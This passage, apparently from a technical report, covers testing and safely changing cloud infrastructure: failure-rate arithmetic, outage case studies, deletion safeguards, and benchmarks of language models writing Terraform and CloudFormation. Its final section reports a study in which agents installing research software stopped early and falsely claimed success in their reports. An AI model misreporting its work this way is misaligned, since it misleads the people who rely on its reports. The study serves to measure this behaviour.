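(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the team would see *n* clean runs less than about 5 per cent of the time.

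| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 25 minutes a run | Time at 3 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 4 hours 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 30 | About 10 per cent | 12.5 hours | 90 seconds |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 125 hours | 15 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,250 hours (52 days) | 2.5 hours |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is a poor approximation when *n* is small.)

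At the prices assumed for the school, 300 runs would cost only about $25. Running ten tests at a time would cut the total time from 125 hours to 12.5, if the quota allows ten test databases. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the team would then need roughly 474 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but they seldom are. If the school runs all 300 tests in one week, they share an account, a region, a version of Terraform and whatever state AWS is in that week. None of them would catch a fault that AWS introduces the following week. Many infrastructure faults are also not random. A given database name is either too long on every run or acceptable on every run, so running the same configuration a second time reveals very little.

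The test runs may also differ from the release. All 300 would start from an empty account, so the 1 per cent bound would apply to building the school's network from scratch, not to moving its live database. Microsoft's faulty snapshot job would have passed any number of test runs in an environment without old snapshots.

Atlassian's clean-up record illustrates this arithmetic. The team reports more than 300 test builds without a failure to delete the infrastructure, which gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. The builds tested successive changes to the code, so they are better evidence than 300 repeats of one configuration. But the bound applies only to deleting that team's test clusters, and another team with different resources would have to build its own record. An AI agent's record of successful changes has the same limits.

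### How many infrastructure programs have tests?

Few public infrastructure programs written in general-purpose languages have any tests. *Reliable Infrastructure as Code for Decentralized Organizations* (Sokolowski, 2024) describes PIPr, a dataset of 37,712 programs in these languages from August 2022. Sokolowski and his colleagues found the programs by searching GitHub for the settings file that every Pulumi, AWS CDK or CDKTF program must have (CDKTF is a version of Terraform for general-purpose languages). The search took two weeks of repeated requests because GitHub returned incomplete and inconsistent results. They then looked for tests by searching for words and file types typical of each kind.

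About 25 per cent of the programs had tests, while other studies had found tests in more than half of public software projects on GitHub. Of the 12,945 Pulumi programs, 118 (0.9 per cent) had unit tests and only 22 had end-to-end tests, which deploy the program and check the result.

Pulumi's figure is probably low because its unit tests need a mock for every resource, whereas an AWS CDK program first produces a complete template that a test can inspect directly. New CDK projects also come with a sample test, although it is commented out.

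These figures describe public code, an unknown share of which is examples and toy projects. Companies' private infrastructure code may have more tests, and some public projects may keep their tests elsewhere. Most Terraform users write in Terraform's own language, which PIPr does not cover. Still, other evidence suggests that professionals find testing difficult. In 44 interviews with senior developers, which Sokolowski and his co-authors cite, "impossible testing" was among the most frequently mentioned differences from ordinary software.

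### Fast tests with simulated resources

Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi built ProTI to reduce the work of unit testing Pulumi programs. ProTI replaces every resource in a program with a simulated one. Each simulated resource checks its settings against the types the provider's plugin lists, then returns invented values in place of those the cloud would supply. The rest of the program runs with these values. ProTI repeats this up to 100 times with different values, favouring very large and very small ones.

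The researchers' web page shows why the repetition matters. The page displays one of three words, which Pulumi picks by drawing a random whole number during deployment. The words have positions 0, 1 and 2, but the faulty program sets the range as 0 to 3. The program crashes only when the number is 3, because no word has that position.

A single live test has a 75 per cent chance of missing this fault, so it takes 11 live tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Each test took about a minute. The preview always missed the fault because it skips code that depends on the number, which doesn't exist until deployment. A simple unit test also missed it. ProTI reported it in all ten trials, in under eight seconds on average.

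However, ProTI also reported a fault in the correct version of the program. Pulumi's type for the random value is only "number", so ProTI tried fractions and values far outside the range, which a real deployment would never produce. ProTI reports a fault in both versions until a developer adds a line stating the range. With that line, it found the real fault every time within two to six runs, and passed the correct program after 100 runs in 21 seconds. With the database added, the 100 runs took 40 seconds, compared with 266 seconds for one live test.

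The researchers then ran ProTI on all 6,081 TypeScript Pulumi programs in PIPr. It could test about 40 per cent of them without changes, and it reported a problem in 68 per cent of those. Most of these reports were not about faults in the infrastructure.

| Reason for the report | Programs |
|---|---|
| Incomplete setup, such as missing settings | 659 |
| The simulation itself failed | 468 |
| ProTI found no type definition for a resource | 416 |
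| An error in the program | 86 |
| An invalid resource setting | 58 |
| Other | 64 |

Nobody knows how many faults these programs contain, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share ProTI found or how many of its reports were false.

ProTI's standard checks can't catch some faults because, like Terraform's schema check, they accept any value of the right type and don't compare a server's address with its subnet's range. ProTI also has no information about the account, so it can't detect a full quota, a missing permission or a name that somebody else has taken.

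Developers can add their own checks to ProTI as plug-ins, which could contain provider rules like those Zodiac confirmed for Azure. The researchers connected two existing tools this way, one that generates unusual test values and one that looks for changes in a program's behaviour between versions. Each plug-in took about 120 lines of code or fewer, but they didn't measure whether either tool helped ProTI find more faults.

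## How far does a bad change reach, and can it be undone?

Tests lower the chance that a change contains a fault. The damage from a fault that gets through depends on how much of the system it affects and whether engineers can undo the change. In slides for a conference talk, AWS (2025) defines blast radius as the greatest impact a failure might have.

A developer can estimate how far a bad change to the late-fee function would reach by searching the code for every place that calls it. Infrastructure has no equivalent search. The school's enrolment site and exam site have separate configurations and state files, so a plan for one never includes the other. But the sites share a network, an AWS account and the DNS records that browsers use to find them, so a mistake in any of these during a change to the enrolment site could take down the exam site.

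### Why separate services fail together

A network failure can also cut off the people who need to repair it. On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the available capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

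Facebook's name servers, which other computers on the internet use to find its sites, made the outage worse. Each one was designed to stop advertising its own address if it couldn't reach the data centres, because that usually means its connection is unhealthy. This is sensible when one location has a fault. But with the backbone gone, the name servers at every location stopped advertising their addresses at once, and they became unreachable although they were still running.

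The engineers couldn't log in remotely because both the normal and the backup access routes were down. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed the same name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

A DNS failure caused a larger chain of failures at AWS in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep the DynamoDB database service's DNS records up to date. One writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. The other applies the plans, and runs as three copies in separate zones (groups of data centres within a region). Each copy checks only once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the current one.

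On 19 October, one copy of the automation ran unusually slowly, and a second copy applied a much newer plan in the meantime. The slow copy's check was out of date by then, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the second copy was deleting old plans, including the one that had just gone live. This left the DNS record for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

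Programs there, including many of AWS's own, could no longer find DynamoDB. New servers failed to launch, Lambda functions returned errors, and some customers couldn't sign in to the web console. Customers couldn't open support cases either.

Part of the failure spread beyond the region through identity checks. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large data sets, used an identity service in Northern Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to, and customers' own configuration didn't show this dependency. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who signed in to Redshift with AWS user credentials couldn't run queries. Customers whose user accounts were stored in Redshift itself weren't affected.

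Services that share an account can also fail together, even if they have nothing else in common. An update to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that on 20 May 2026 Google Cloud took the hosting company Railway offline by blocking its account. Railway's customers may never have dealt with Google.

### What a gradual release saves

Suppose a change has a 1 per cent chance of causing a 24-hour outage, and 1,000 customers depend on the service. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the duration and the number of customers:

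0.01 × 24 × 1,000 = 240 customer-hours

Now suppose the team releases the change to 20 customers first, sees any fault there and stops. The expected loss is then:

0.01 × 24 × 20 = 4.8 customer-hours

The change is just as likely to be faulty, but a fault now means 480 lost customer-hours instead of 24,000. To get the same reduction in expected loss from testing alone, the team would have to lower the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to 0.02 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is that low takes 15,000 clean runs, or about 260 days of continuous testing at 25 minutes a run.

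Engineers call the first small group the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20 per cent of requests. If that version receives 5 per cent of traffic, 1 per cent of all requests fail. Google describes this as a very simple model. It assumes that traffic is even and that the team takes about as long to notice and reverse the fault as it would after a full release.

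A 1 per cent error rate may look like normal daily variation, so the team has to measure the canary's errors separately and compare them with the old version's over the same period.

The calculation for the 20 customers also assumes that the team always detects the fault. If the team detects only a share *d* of faults at the first stage and releases the rest to everyone, the expected loss is 0.01 × 24 × (20*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*)).

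| Share of faults seen at the first stage | Expected loss in customer-hours |
|---|---|
| All | 4.8 |
| 90 per cent | 28.3 |
| 50 per cent | 122.4 |
| None | 240 |

If the first group catches 90 per cent of faults, the missed faults account for 24 of the 28.3 customer-hours. Halving that group to 10 customers would cut the total by only about 2 customer-hours, and might raise it, since 10 customers are less likely to trigger the fault. Google advises making the canary large enough, and running it long enough, to represent the full release.

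Amazon builds long waits into its releases for this reason. Graphite's *how amazon deploys code*, a blog post by a company that sells developer tools, quotes an Amazon article that says a typical release waits at least one hour after reaching the first machine and at least 12 hours after reaching the first group of regions. Some stages also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain kind.

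### Changes that resist gradual release

Some faults appear only after any reasonable waiting period has ended, as in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025. Google notes that performance problems typically show up only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight, when traffic is low, will miss them.

Other changes, such as moving the school's only enrolment database, affect every customer at once because everyone shares the thing that changes. The engineer can only compare the site before and after the move. Google considers such comparisons risky because a service's behaviour varies a great deal over time. If the school moved its database on a Sunday night, the engineer would be comparing a quiet weekend with a busy Monday.

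Even when a team can split a change, the canary may share a database or network with the old version, so a fault in the canary can harm both versions. A new web server that floods the database with slow queries would slow the site for every student, including those still using the old servers. The engineer might then see no difference between the two groups and conclude that the new version is fine.

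Engineers can redesign a system to make its changes easier to split. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* recommends dividing a service into cells, complete copies that each serve some of the customers and share no data. With ten equal cells, a failure in one leaves 90 per cent of requests unaffected. If the school had ten campuses, it could give each one its own network, server and database, and change the network one campus at a time.

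The school would then have ten databases to update and ten sets of records to combine for any report on the whole school. AWS's *Cell deployment* describes releasing software to many cells as very complex and automation as essential from the beginning. Cells also need a router to send each request to the right cell, and a bad change to the router can affect every cell. AWS recommends keeping the router as thin as possible.

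Having several copies of a program doesn't help if they all control the same thing. AWS ran three independent copies of DynamoDB's DNS program in separate zones so that the service would survive the loss of one, but all three wrote to a single record for the region. AWS's *implement change* describes one of the company's most important release rules, which is to avoid changing several zones of a region at the same time, but a record that serves the whole region can't be changed one zone at a time.

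After the outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers, can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. A similar rule at the school might stop any automated job that tries to delete more than two resources in an hour, whatever the reason.

### How a team undoes a change

Some changes are much easier to reverse than others.

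| What the team can do | Example at the school | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old setting | Reopen the port for payment confirmations | The hours in which paid students appeared as owing money |
| Rebuild the resource | Create a deleted web server again from its disk image | The old identifier, and any file stored only on that server |
| Restore data from a copy | Rebuild the database from last night's snapshot | Enrolments made since the snapshot |
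| Nothing | Close a database that was open to the internet | Any records that a stranger has already copied |

A bad change can cause other problems that continue after a team restores the old setting, even if restoring it is quick, as it usually is for a firewall rule. AWS restored DynamoDB's DNS information about two and a half hours after the record became empty, but launches of new servers didn't return to normal for about another eleven hours.

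The delay came from leases, which are short-term records that let AWS's management software control each physical server. The software needs DynamoDB to renew them every few minutes, so they gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew all of them at once, which took so long that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the software, which allowed it to renew the leases. That still left a long queue of network settings for new servers, which disrupted the load balancers.

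Facebook's engineers worried about a similar surge. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have caused new crashes. They brought services back gradually, drawing on regular drills in which they take a service, data centre or region offline. Facebook had never held a drill for the loss of the whole backbone.

Reverting the code is the standard way to undo a bad application release. A developer who has broken the late-fee function can restore the previous version, and the function will calculate fees as it did before. Any wrong bills already sent still need correcting.

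Suppose instead that the school's engineer deletes the database's section of the configuration by mistake and applies the change, which destroys the database. The engineer notices, restores yesterday's file and applies it, and Terraform creates a new database with the right name, size and network. The new database has no enrolments, because the file held only the old one's settings. A check that compares the configuration with the real infrastructure would still report that everything matches.

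### An edit that deletes a database

Editing a resource's configuration can delete the resource, even if no line is removed. In CloudFormation, AWS's equivalent of Terraform, the effect of an edit depends on which property changes. According to AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources*, CloudFormation may update the resource without disturbing it, interrupt it for a while, or replace it. To replace a resource, CloudFormation usually creates a new one, points everything that used the old one to the new one, and then deletes the old one.

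In AWS's example, an engineer changes a database's port number from 5432 to 5433, and CloudFormation creates a new, empty database on port 5433 and deletes the old one. The one-number edit looks like the firewall changes that reviewers approve every week.

AWS documents what happens when an engineer changes each property of a database, and the effects are hard to guess. Adding storage causes no interruption, changing the machine type causes some, and changing the character set or where AWS stores the backups replaces the database. Adding or removing a property of this last kind in the configuration file can also trigger a replacement, even if the property's actual value stays the same. An engineer who tidies the file by writing out a default value might therefore lose the data.

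Staging might not reveal the problem. If the test database holds no records, replacing it loses no data, and the site connects to the new one without an error.

When CloudFormation replaces a database, it also deletes all the automated snapshots, which most people rely on as backups, and keeps only those taken by hand. Deleting the whole group of resources can be safer, because CloudFormation then saves a snapshot of most standalone databases by default. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes a setting that makes CloudFormation keep the old resource after a replacement, or take a snapshot of it first, but someone has to add the setting to the file beforehand.

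If an engineer has given the database a fixed name, CloudFormation rejects any edit that requires replacing the database unless the name changes too. This safeguard is accidental, and it doesn't cover databases with automatically generated names.

By default, Terraform replaces a resource by deleting the old one before it creates the new one. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that many resources need unique names, so the two often can't exist together. If the provider rejects the new database, perhaps because the account has reached a quota, the school has no database. An engineer can tell Terraform to create the new resource first, which avoids that gap, but the new database is still empty. Terraform's plan shows replacements, but that helps only if someone reads it and knows what the resource contains.

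### Safeguards against deletion

Providers offer protections that block the deletion of data, delay it, or keep a copy afterwards. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* and related pages describe these protections for its managed databases.

| Safeguard | What it does | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | AWS rejects every request to delete the database | An engineer can turn it off by editing the settings |
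| Final snapshot | AWS copies the database before deleting it | Whoever makes the request can skip it |
| Retained automated backups | AWS keeps its regular backups after the deletion | They expire as they would have done anyway |
| Automated backups copied to another region | They survive even if the local ones don't | Someone has to set up the copying in advance |
| Manual snapshots | They stay until someone deletes them | They are only as recent as the last time someone took one |

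The defaults matter because few people think about deletion on the day they create a database. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deletion protection is on by default for databases created in the web console. Terraform doesn't use the console, so an engineer should set the protection explicitly. The console also makes people type "delete me" before it deletes a database, while a script only has to give the database's name and state whether to take a final snapshot.

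Automated backups can expire before anyone notices they are needed. CloudFormation sets the retention period to one day by default, and the maximum is 35. If the school uses the default, deletes its database by mistake on a Friday evening and doesn't notice until Monday, the backups will probably be gone, even if it chose to retain them. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly recommends also taking a final snapshot, which doesn't expire with the automated backups.

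According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* documentation, a database deletion can't be canceled once it has begun. AWS tells customers who delete a database by accident to contact its support team immediately because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days, but that is too uncertain to plan around.

Soft deletion, which Azure offers for storage containers, hides a resource but keeps its contents for a set time so the owner can restore it. With a waiting period, the owner gets a warning and the resource keeps running until it is deleted later. Soft deletion fails if nobody notices the loss in time, and a waiting period fails if nobody reads the warning. Protection can also vary within one provider. Microsoft's team couldn't restore its deleted database server in South Brazil the way owners can restore storage containers.

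Terraform has its own safeguard, a setting called prevent_destroy. When an engineer adds it to a resource, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete or replace that resource. If the school had set it on the database, an edit that required replacing it would have produced an error.

However, HashiCorp explains that Terraform reads the setting from the configuration and doesn't record it in the state file. If an engineer deletes the database's whole section, that removes the setting too, and Terraform plans the deletion as usual. For the same reason, the setting wouldn't have protected the exam server in the run with last year's state file. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the database through the web console or a script.

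HashiCorp advises using Terraform's prevent_destroy setting sparingly. It blocks some legitimate changes, and it stops the command that deletes a test environment, much as Atlassian's protected servers did. Terraform accepts only a fixed value for the setting, so one file can't use a variable to turn it on in production and off in tests.

Deletion protection at the provider covers more cases than Terraform's setting, since AWS applies it to every request, whichever tool or person sent it. The two work well together because Terraform's setting gives an error during planning, before anything has changed, and AWS's still applies if somebody removes the section from the file.

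### How UniSuper lost its private cloud

In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the environment that ran many of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members and over $135 billion invested. UniSuper had not requested the deletion, and nobody had made a change that day.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the incident to early 2023. UniSuper used a service that runs a customer's virtual machines in a private cloud, a set of machines reserved for that customer. Google's staff used an internal tool to place one of these private clouds where there was enough capacity, and left one field blank. The system filled in a default that nobody knew about, which set the private cloud to be deleted automatically after one year.

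The private cloud then worked normally for a year. Google replaced the internal tool in late 2023, but the one-year term that the tool had set stayed in place. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google normally warns customers before carrying out deletions they have requested. The customer hadn't requested this one, so Google sent no warning.

The published accounts differ on how far the deletion reached. In a joint statement of 8 May, UniSuper (2024) and Google Cloud said that UniSuper had copies in two "geographies" and that the deletion removed both. In a later account, which UniSuper's page recommends as a clarification, Google said that the deletion affected one private cloud across two zones in a single region and that UniSuper's other private clouds were unharmed. The two geographies were probably the two zones. Either way, the copies protected UniSuper against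 a fire or a power cut at one site, but both belonged to the subscription that Google's system deleted.

Recovery meant rebuilding hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, along with their network and security settings. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) quotes UniSuper's chief executive as saying that services would start to return on 9 May and that members would at first see their balances as of 29 April.

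Backups made this possible, although the accounts differ on which ones. The joint statement credits backups with "an additional service provider". Google also credits backups in its own storage service, in the same region, which the deletion didn't affect. The Pragmatic Engineer, writing before Google published its explanation, concluded that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without the outside copy. Google's explanation makes that less certain, but the outside copy would still have mattered if Google had lost or blocked UniSuper's whole account, as it later did with Railway's.

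A test before release would probably have had to run for a year to find this fault, because the private cloud did everything UniSuper needed until then. A gradual release wouldn't have helped either. An engineer could have found the problem by reading the finished system's settings and questioning the expiry date, but only if the system showed that setting and someone thought to look. After the incident, Google reviewed all of its customers' private clouds for the same problem. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, customers can now set up such environments themselves and would receive a warning before a deletion.

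### Reducing the loss when testing fails

A team can prepare for faults like UniSuper's without knowing what they will be. Before the school moves its database into a private network, the engineer could take a manual snapshot and turn on deletion protection, then keep the old database for a month after the move. These steps don't make the move less likely to fail, but if it does, the school can return to the old database or, at worst, restore the snapshot.

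If the school takes a snapshot every night and receives 40 enrolments a day, a failure at a random moment would still lose about 20 enrolments on average, but staff could ask those students to enrol again. Without a copy, the school would lose nine years of records.

Recovery is also easier to test than many changes are. The engineer can restore the snapshot into a separate account that is as well protected as production, check the records and time the process, repeating the test as often as the budget allows. The school would then know before the move how long a restore takes. AWS is also adding tests of the recovery process that broke down in October 2025, in addition to its existing large-scale tests.

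Snapshots and spare databases cost money, and deletion protection adds a step when the school does want to delete something. Such safeguards can also conflict with security. Facebook's precautions against intruders delayed its own engineers during an outage, but the company still considered them worthwhile because such outages should be rare.

The school also has to decide who can delete the copies. If the engineer's credentials can turn off deletion protection, delete the database and delete its snapshots, a mistaken script or an AI agent using those credentials could do all three. A snapshot in a separate account that those credentials can't change would survive.

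## How often does infrastructure written by language models deploy?

A language model can write the school's configuration from a short request, and an agent can apply it. If the model often gets the configuration wrong, the school has to rely more on its snapshots and deletion protection. Researchers measure how often models get configurations right with benchmarks, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. The benchmarks differ widely in what counts as a correct answer.

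Suppose a model writes the configuration for the school's private database. One benchmark might pass it because the text is valid, and another because Terraform can compute a plan that obeys a written rule, such as "no public address". A third might deploy it to an AWS emulator, and a fourth might create the database on AWS itself. Even if the configuration passed all four, the accounts office's nightly export could still break.

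### Valid text and plans that follow rules

IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024, contains 458 plain-English requests for AWS infrastructure, each of which a model must answer with a Terraform configuration. An answer passes if Terraform can compute a plan from it and the plan satisfies rules that a person wrote for that request. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 19.36 per cent of the tasks, compared with 86.6 per cent of the short Python problems in another benchmark, EvalPlus.

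GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models do much better. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, July 2026) updated 186 of the tasks to current versions of Terraform and its AWS plugin, and recorded the step at which each answer failed. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model that runs on a single local machine. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in one attempt, without access to documentation. The figures for plans are calculated from the number of failures at each step.

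| Standard for a pass | Qwen 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is valid | 22.6 per cent | 59.1 per cent | 84.9 per cent |
| Terraform can also compute a plan | 18.8 per cent | 51.1 per cent | 77.4 per cent |
| The plan also satisfies the rules | 14.0 per cent | 41.4 per cent | 62.4 per cent |

The same set of answers earns GPT-5.4 a score of 85, 77 or 62 per cent, depending on the standard.

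GPT-5.4 writes valid Terraform much more often than GPT-4o, but its valid plans break the rules about as often. GPT-4o produced 95 valid plans, of which 18 (19 per cent) broke a rule, and GPT-5.4 produced 144, of which 28 (19 per cent) did. A better model evidently knows more of the provider's attribute names, but this doesn't help it work out what the person making the request wanted.

Some of these failures come from flaws in the benchmark. When Jouini showed GPT-4o the text of the rules, 11 of the 14 rule failures that had remained after several retries disappeared. Those rules mostly checked labels inside the file. One required a storage bucket to have the label "example", which the request never mentioned. Four other tasks need a zip file that the test setup doesn't contain, so no single-attempt method solved them.

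GPT-4o's score rose from 41.4 to 70.4 per cent when it could look up the provider's documentation, and to 84.4 per cent when it also received error messages and up to three more attempts. Nearly all the gain came by the second attempt, and the model used every attempt on about 16 per cent of the tasks. Jouini didn't give GPT-5.4 the same help, so its score with documentation and retries is unknown.

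Even with documentation and retries, GPT-4o passed only 56 per cent of the 25 tasks about access permissions, compared with at least 83 per cent of the tasks for each of the other six services that Jouini lists. The tasks are also small, with 84 of the 186 needing only one resource and six needing seven or more.

### Edits to existing code

Engineers more often change a configuration than write one from scratch. *SWE-InfraBench* tests models on such changes with 100 tasks from AWS CDK projects that average ten files. Each task leaves out a block of a project's code and includes an instruction for replacing it, such as adding a web address that accepts orders and passes them to an existing program. An answer must pass every test for its task, and the tests check the resulting template without deploying it.

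The benchmark's results appeared in June 2026, but the newest models tested date from spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 20 models, with 34 per cent in one attempt at each task. OpenAI's o3 scored 23 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 18 per cent. Over five attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time on average and solved 41 per cent of the tasks at least once.

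On a second attempt, Claude's score rose to 44 per cent with only short error messages and to 64 per cent with the full test output. The researchers warn that the second figure may be too optimistic, because the output often contains the expected value. If a failed test shows that a timeout should be 600 seconds, the model can copy the number without working out why. A live cloud doesn't come with tests that contain the right answers. Jouini describes the reverse problem with Terraform's own messages, which can state that an argument is "not expected here" without naming the correct one.

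### Scoring against an emulator

The original IaC-Eval benchmark requires an AWS account, because Terraform contacts the provider to compute a plan. In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (December 2025), Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues replaced AWS with the emulator LocalStack so that researchers don't have to manage accounts, leftovers from one test in a shared account can't affect the next, and nobody can create real resources by accident. The emulator also removes the network delays and request limits that slowed the original benchmark.

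GPT-4o passed 27.1 per cent of the tasks in this setup. Nekrasov and colleagues then tried several ways of finding relevant passages in Terraform's documentation and adding them to the request. The best raised the pass rate to 62.6 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from a rise in the share of valid configurations, from 37.2 to 83.2 per cent. Among the valid ones, the share that also satisfied the rules rose only from 72.9 to 75.3 per cent. This agrees with the pattern in Jouini's results, although both studies took their rules from IaC-Eval.

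An emulator's errors can make a pass wrong, and LocalStack differs from AWS on many requests. The effect here is probably small, because a configuration only has to produce a plan to pass, and nobody applied the plans, even to LocalStack. The emulator's accuracy matters mainly when Terraform looks something up while planning, such as a machine image. A benchmark that also applied each plan to LocalStack would depend on its accuracy much more, and could pass a configuration that AWS rejects. Nekrasov and colleagues don't list the emulator's accuracy as a limitation.

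The researchers also checked the benchmark's own reference scripts. Only 59 per cent produced a plan, so a model that copied them word for word would have failed 41 per cent of the tasks. Some of the failing scripts had probably worked in 2024 but broke when Terraform's AWS plugin changed. The researchers also corrected 117 of the 458 rule files because they contained errors or rejected valid alternatives. GPT-4's original score of 19.36 per cent may therefore have been too low.

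GPT-4o scored 27.1 per cent in one study and 41.4 per cent in another, on differently repaired versions of the same benchmark. The studies also used different subsets of the tasks and different prompts. If two models were tested in separate studies like these, a 14-point difference between their scores would not show that one was better.

### Deploying to AWS

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested infrastructure code written by language models by deploying it to AWS. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, released in June 2025, has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. It uses CloudFormation because a failed Terraform run can leave resources behind, and cleaning up after hundreds of tests would be impractical. CloudFormation groups everything a template creates into a stack, which a script can delete all at once.

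Each template goes through a formatting check, a linter and then a live deployment. If it fails at any step, the model gets an error message and writes a new version. The first two messages at each step only name the check that failed, and up to four more include the full error text. The table shows the share of tasks for which each model had produced a deployable template by a given attempt.

| Model | 1st attempt | 5th | 10th | 15th |
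|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2 per cent | 64.9 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8 per cent | 66.7 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 per cent | 42.5 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.9 per cent | 53.6 | 68.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 per cent | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| o3-mini | 20.8 per cent | 39.0 | 66.2 | 72.1 |

The models had similar deployment rates at first but very different rates by the end, so the main difference between them was how well they used error messages. Showing them the whole conversation also helped. When Claude 3.5 saw only its latest template and error, it often brought back mistakes it had already fixed, and it needed an average of 5.41 attempts instead of 4.55.

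Zhang and colleagues also report a success rate of 98 per cent for the two Claude models, but the models reached it with help from a cloud engineer who had the reference template at hand. The engineer wrote explicit corrections, such as which address range to give a network.

Of the templates that passed the linter, 42.7 per cent failed when AWS tried to create the resources. Earlier benchmarks that checked only the text would have counted all of them as correct. In a separate test that checked only syntax, Claude 3.5 passed 79.7 per cent of IaC-Eval's Terraform tasks at the first attempt and all of them within seven. The reference answers for those tasks average 42 lines, compared with 155, so the gap between 79.7 and 30.2 per cent is due to both the easier tasks and the weaker check.

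Templates written by people also fail in an unfamiliar account. To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected about 900 public templates, of which 465 passed a size limit and the linter. Only 200 remained after test deployments, and the researchers had to repair problems such as missing networks and outdated values before they settled on 153. A first-attempt rate of 30 per cent looks less poor by comparison, although the public templates were not written for an empty test account.

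### Deployed infrastructure that does the wrong thing

A successful deployment shows that AWS accepted the template. To check whether the templates also met the request, a cloud expert listed the required resources and settings for 51 randomly chosen tasks, and the researchers compared each model's last template with that list. On average, 58.8 per cent of the templates contained all the required resources, 40.5 per cent had all the required settings, and 25.2 per cent had both. Claude 3.7 did best, with 31.4 per cent.

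The expert's list may be stricter than a real user would be, because plain English requests leave choices open and a template can make a reasonable choice that isn't on the list. But if the school asked for daily backups kept for 30 days and the template used AWS's shorter default, the deployment would succeed and nobody would know until they needed an old backup.

The security results look worse. Zhang and colleagues ran the policy tool Checkov on the templates that had deployed, and only 8.4 per cent of those with applicable rules passed every one, although the templates passed 75.3 per cent of the individual checks. A template that faced nine rules, and had an independent 0.753 probability of passing each, would pass all nine about 8 per cent of the time (0.753⁹). Nearly all the templates would therefore need at least one correction to meet Checkov's full list, but this doesn't mean that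 nearly all of them were dangerous. Storage buckets, Lambda functions and firewall groups accounted for 55.1 per cent of the failures.

Error messages can't help a model fix these faults, because AWS doesn't return an error when a firewall is too open. Fifteen rounds of deployment feedback therefore correct only the faults that make deployment fail.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-5.4 is the newest in the four infrastructure benchmarks, but it was scored on plans, so its result can't be compared with the deployment rates above. A current model would very probably deploy more templates at the first attempt than Claude 3.5 did. It is less certain that its templates would match the request more often, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 each broke the rules in 19 per cent of their valid plans.

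### When an agent stops too early

In these benchmarks, a program checks whether the model has succeeded, but an agent working alone has to judge its own work and can be wrong. The clearest figures come from a related task, installing research software. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set agents 51 of these tasks. For each one, the agent received a published paper, its code and a new virtual machine with nothing relevant installed, and had between 10 and 60 minutes to make the software work. A hidden test then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper.

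In the June 2026 study, the five models' success rates ranged from 7.8 to 51.0 per cent. Of the 255 runs, 181 failed, and in 102 of those failures the agent ended the run itself with time and steps remaining. In 60 of those 102, the agent claimed success in its written report, and in another 32 it claimed partial success.

The last column gives the minimum share of each model's claims of success that were false. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, passed 26 tasks and wrongly claimed success on 12 others where it had stopped by itself. It made at most 26 true claims, so at least 32 per cent of its claims (12 of 38) were false.

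| Model | Tasks passed, out of 51 | False claims of success after stopping | Minimum share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 32 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 17 per cent |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 | 52 per cent |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 11 | 65 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 17 | 81 per cent |

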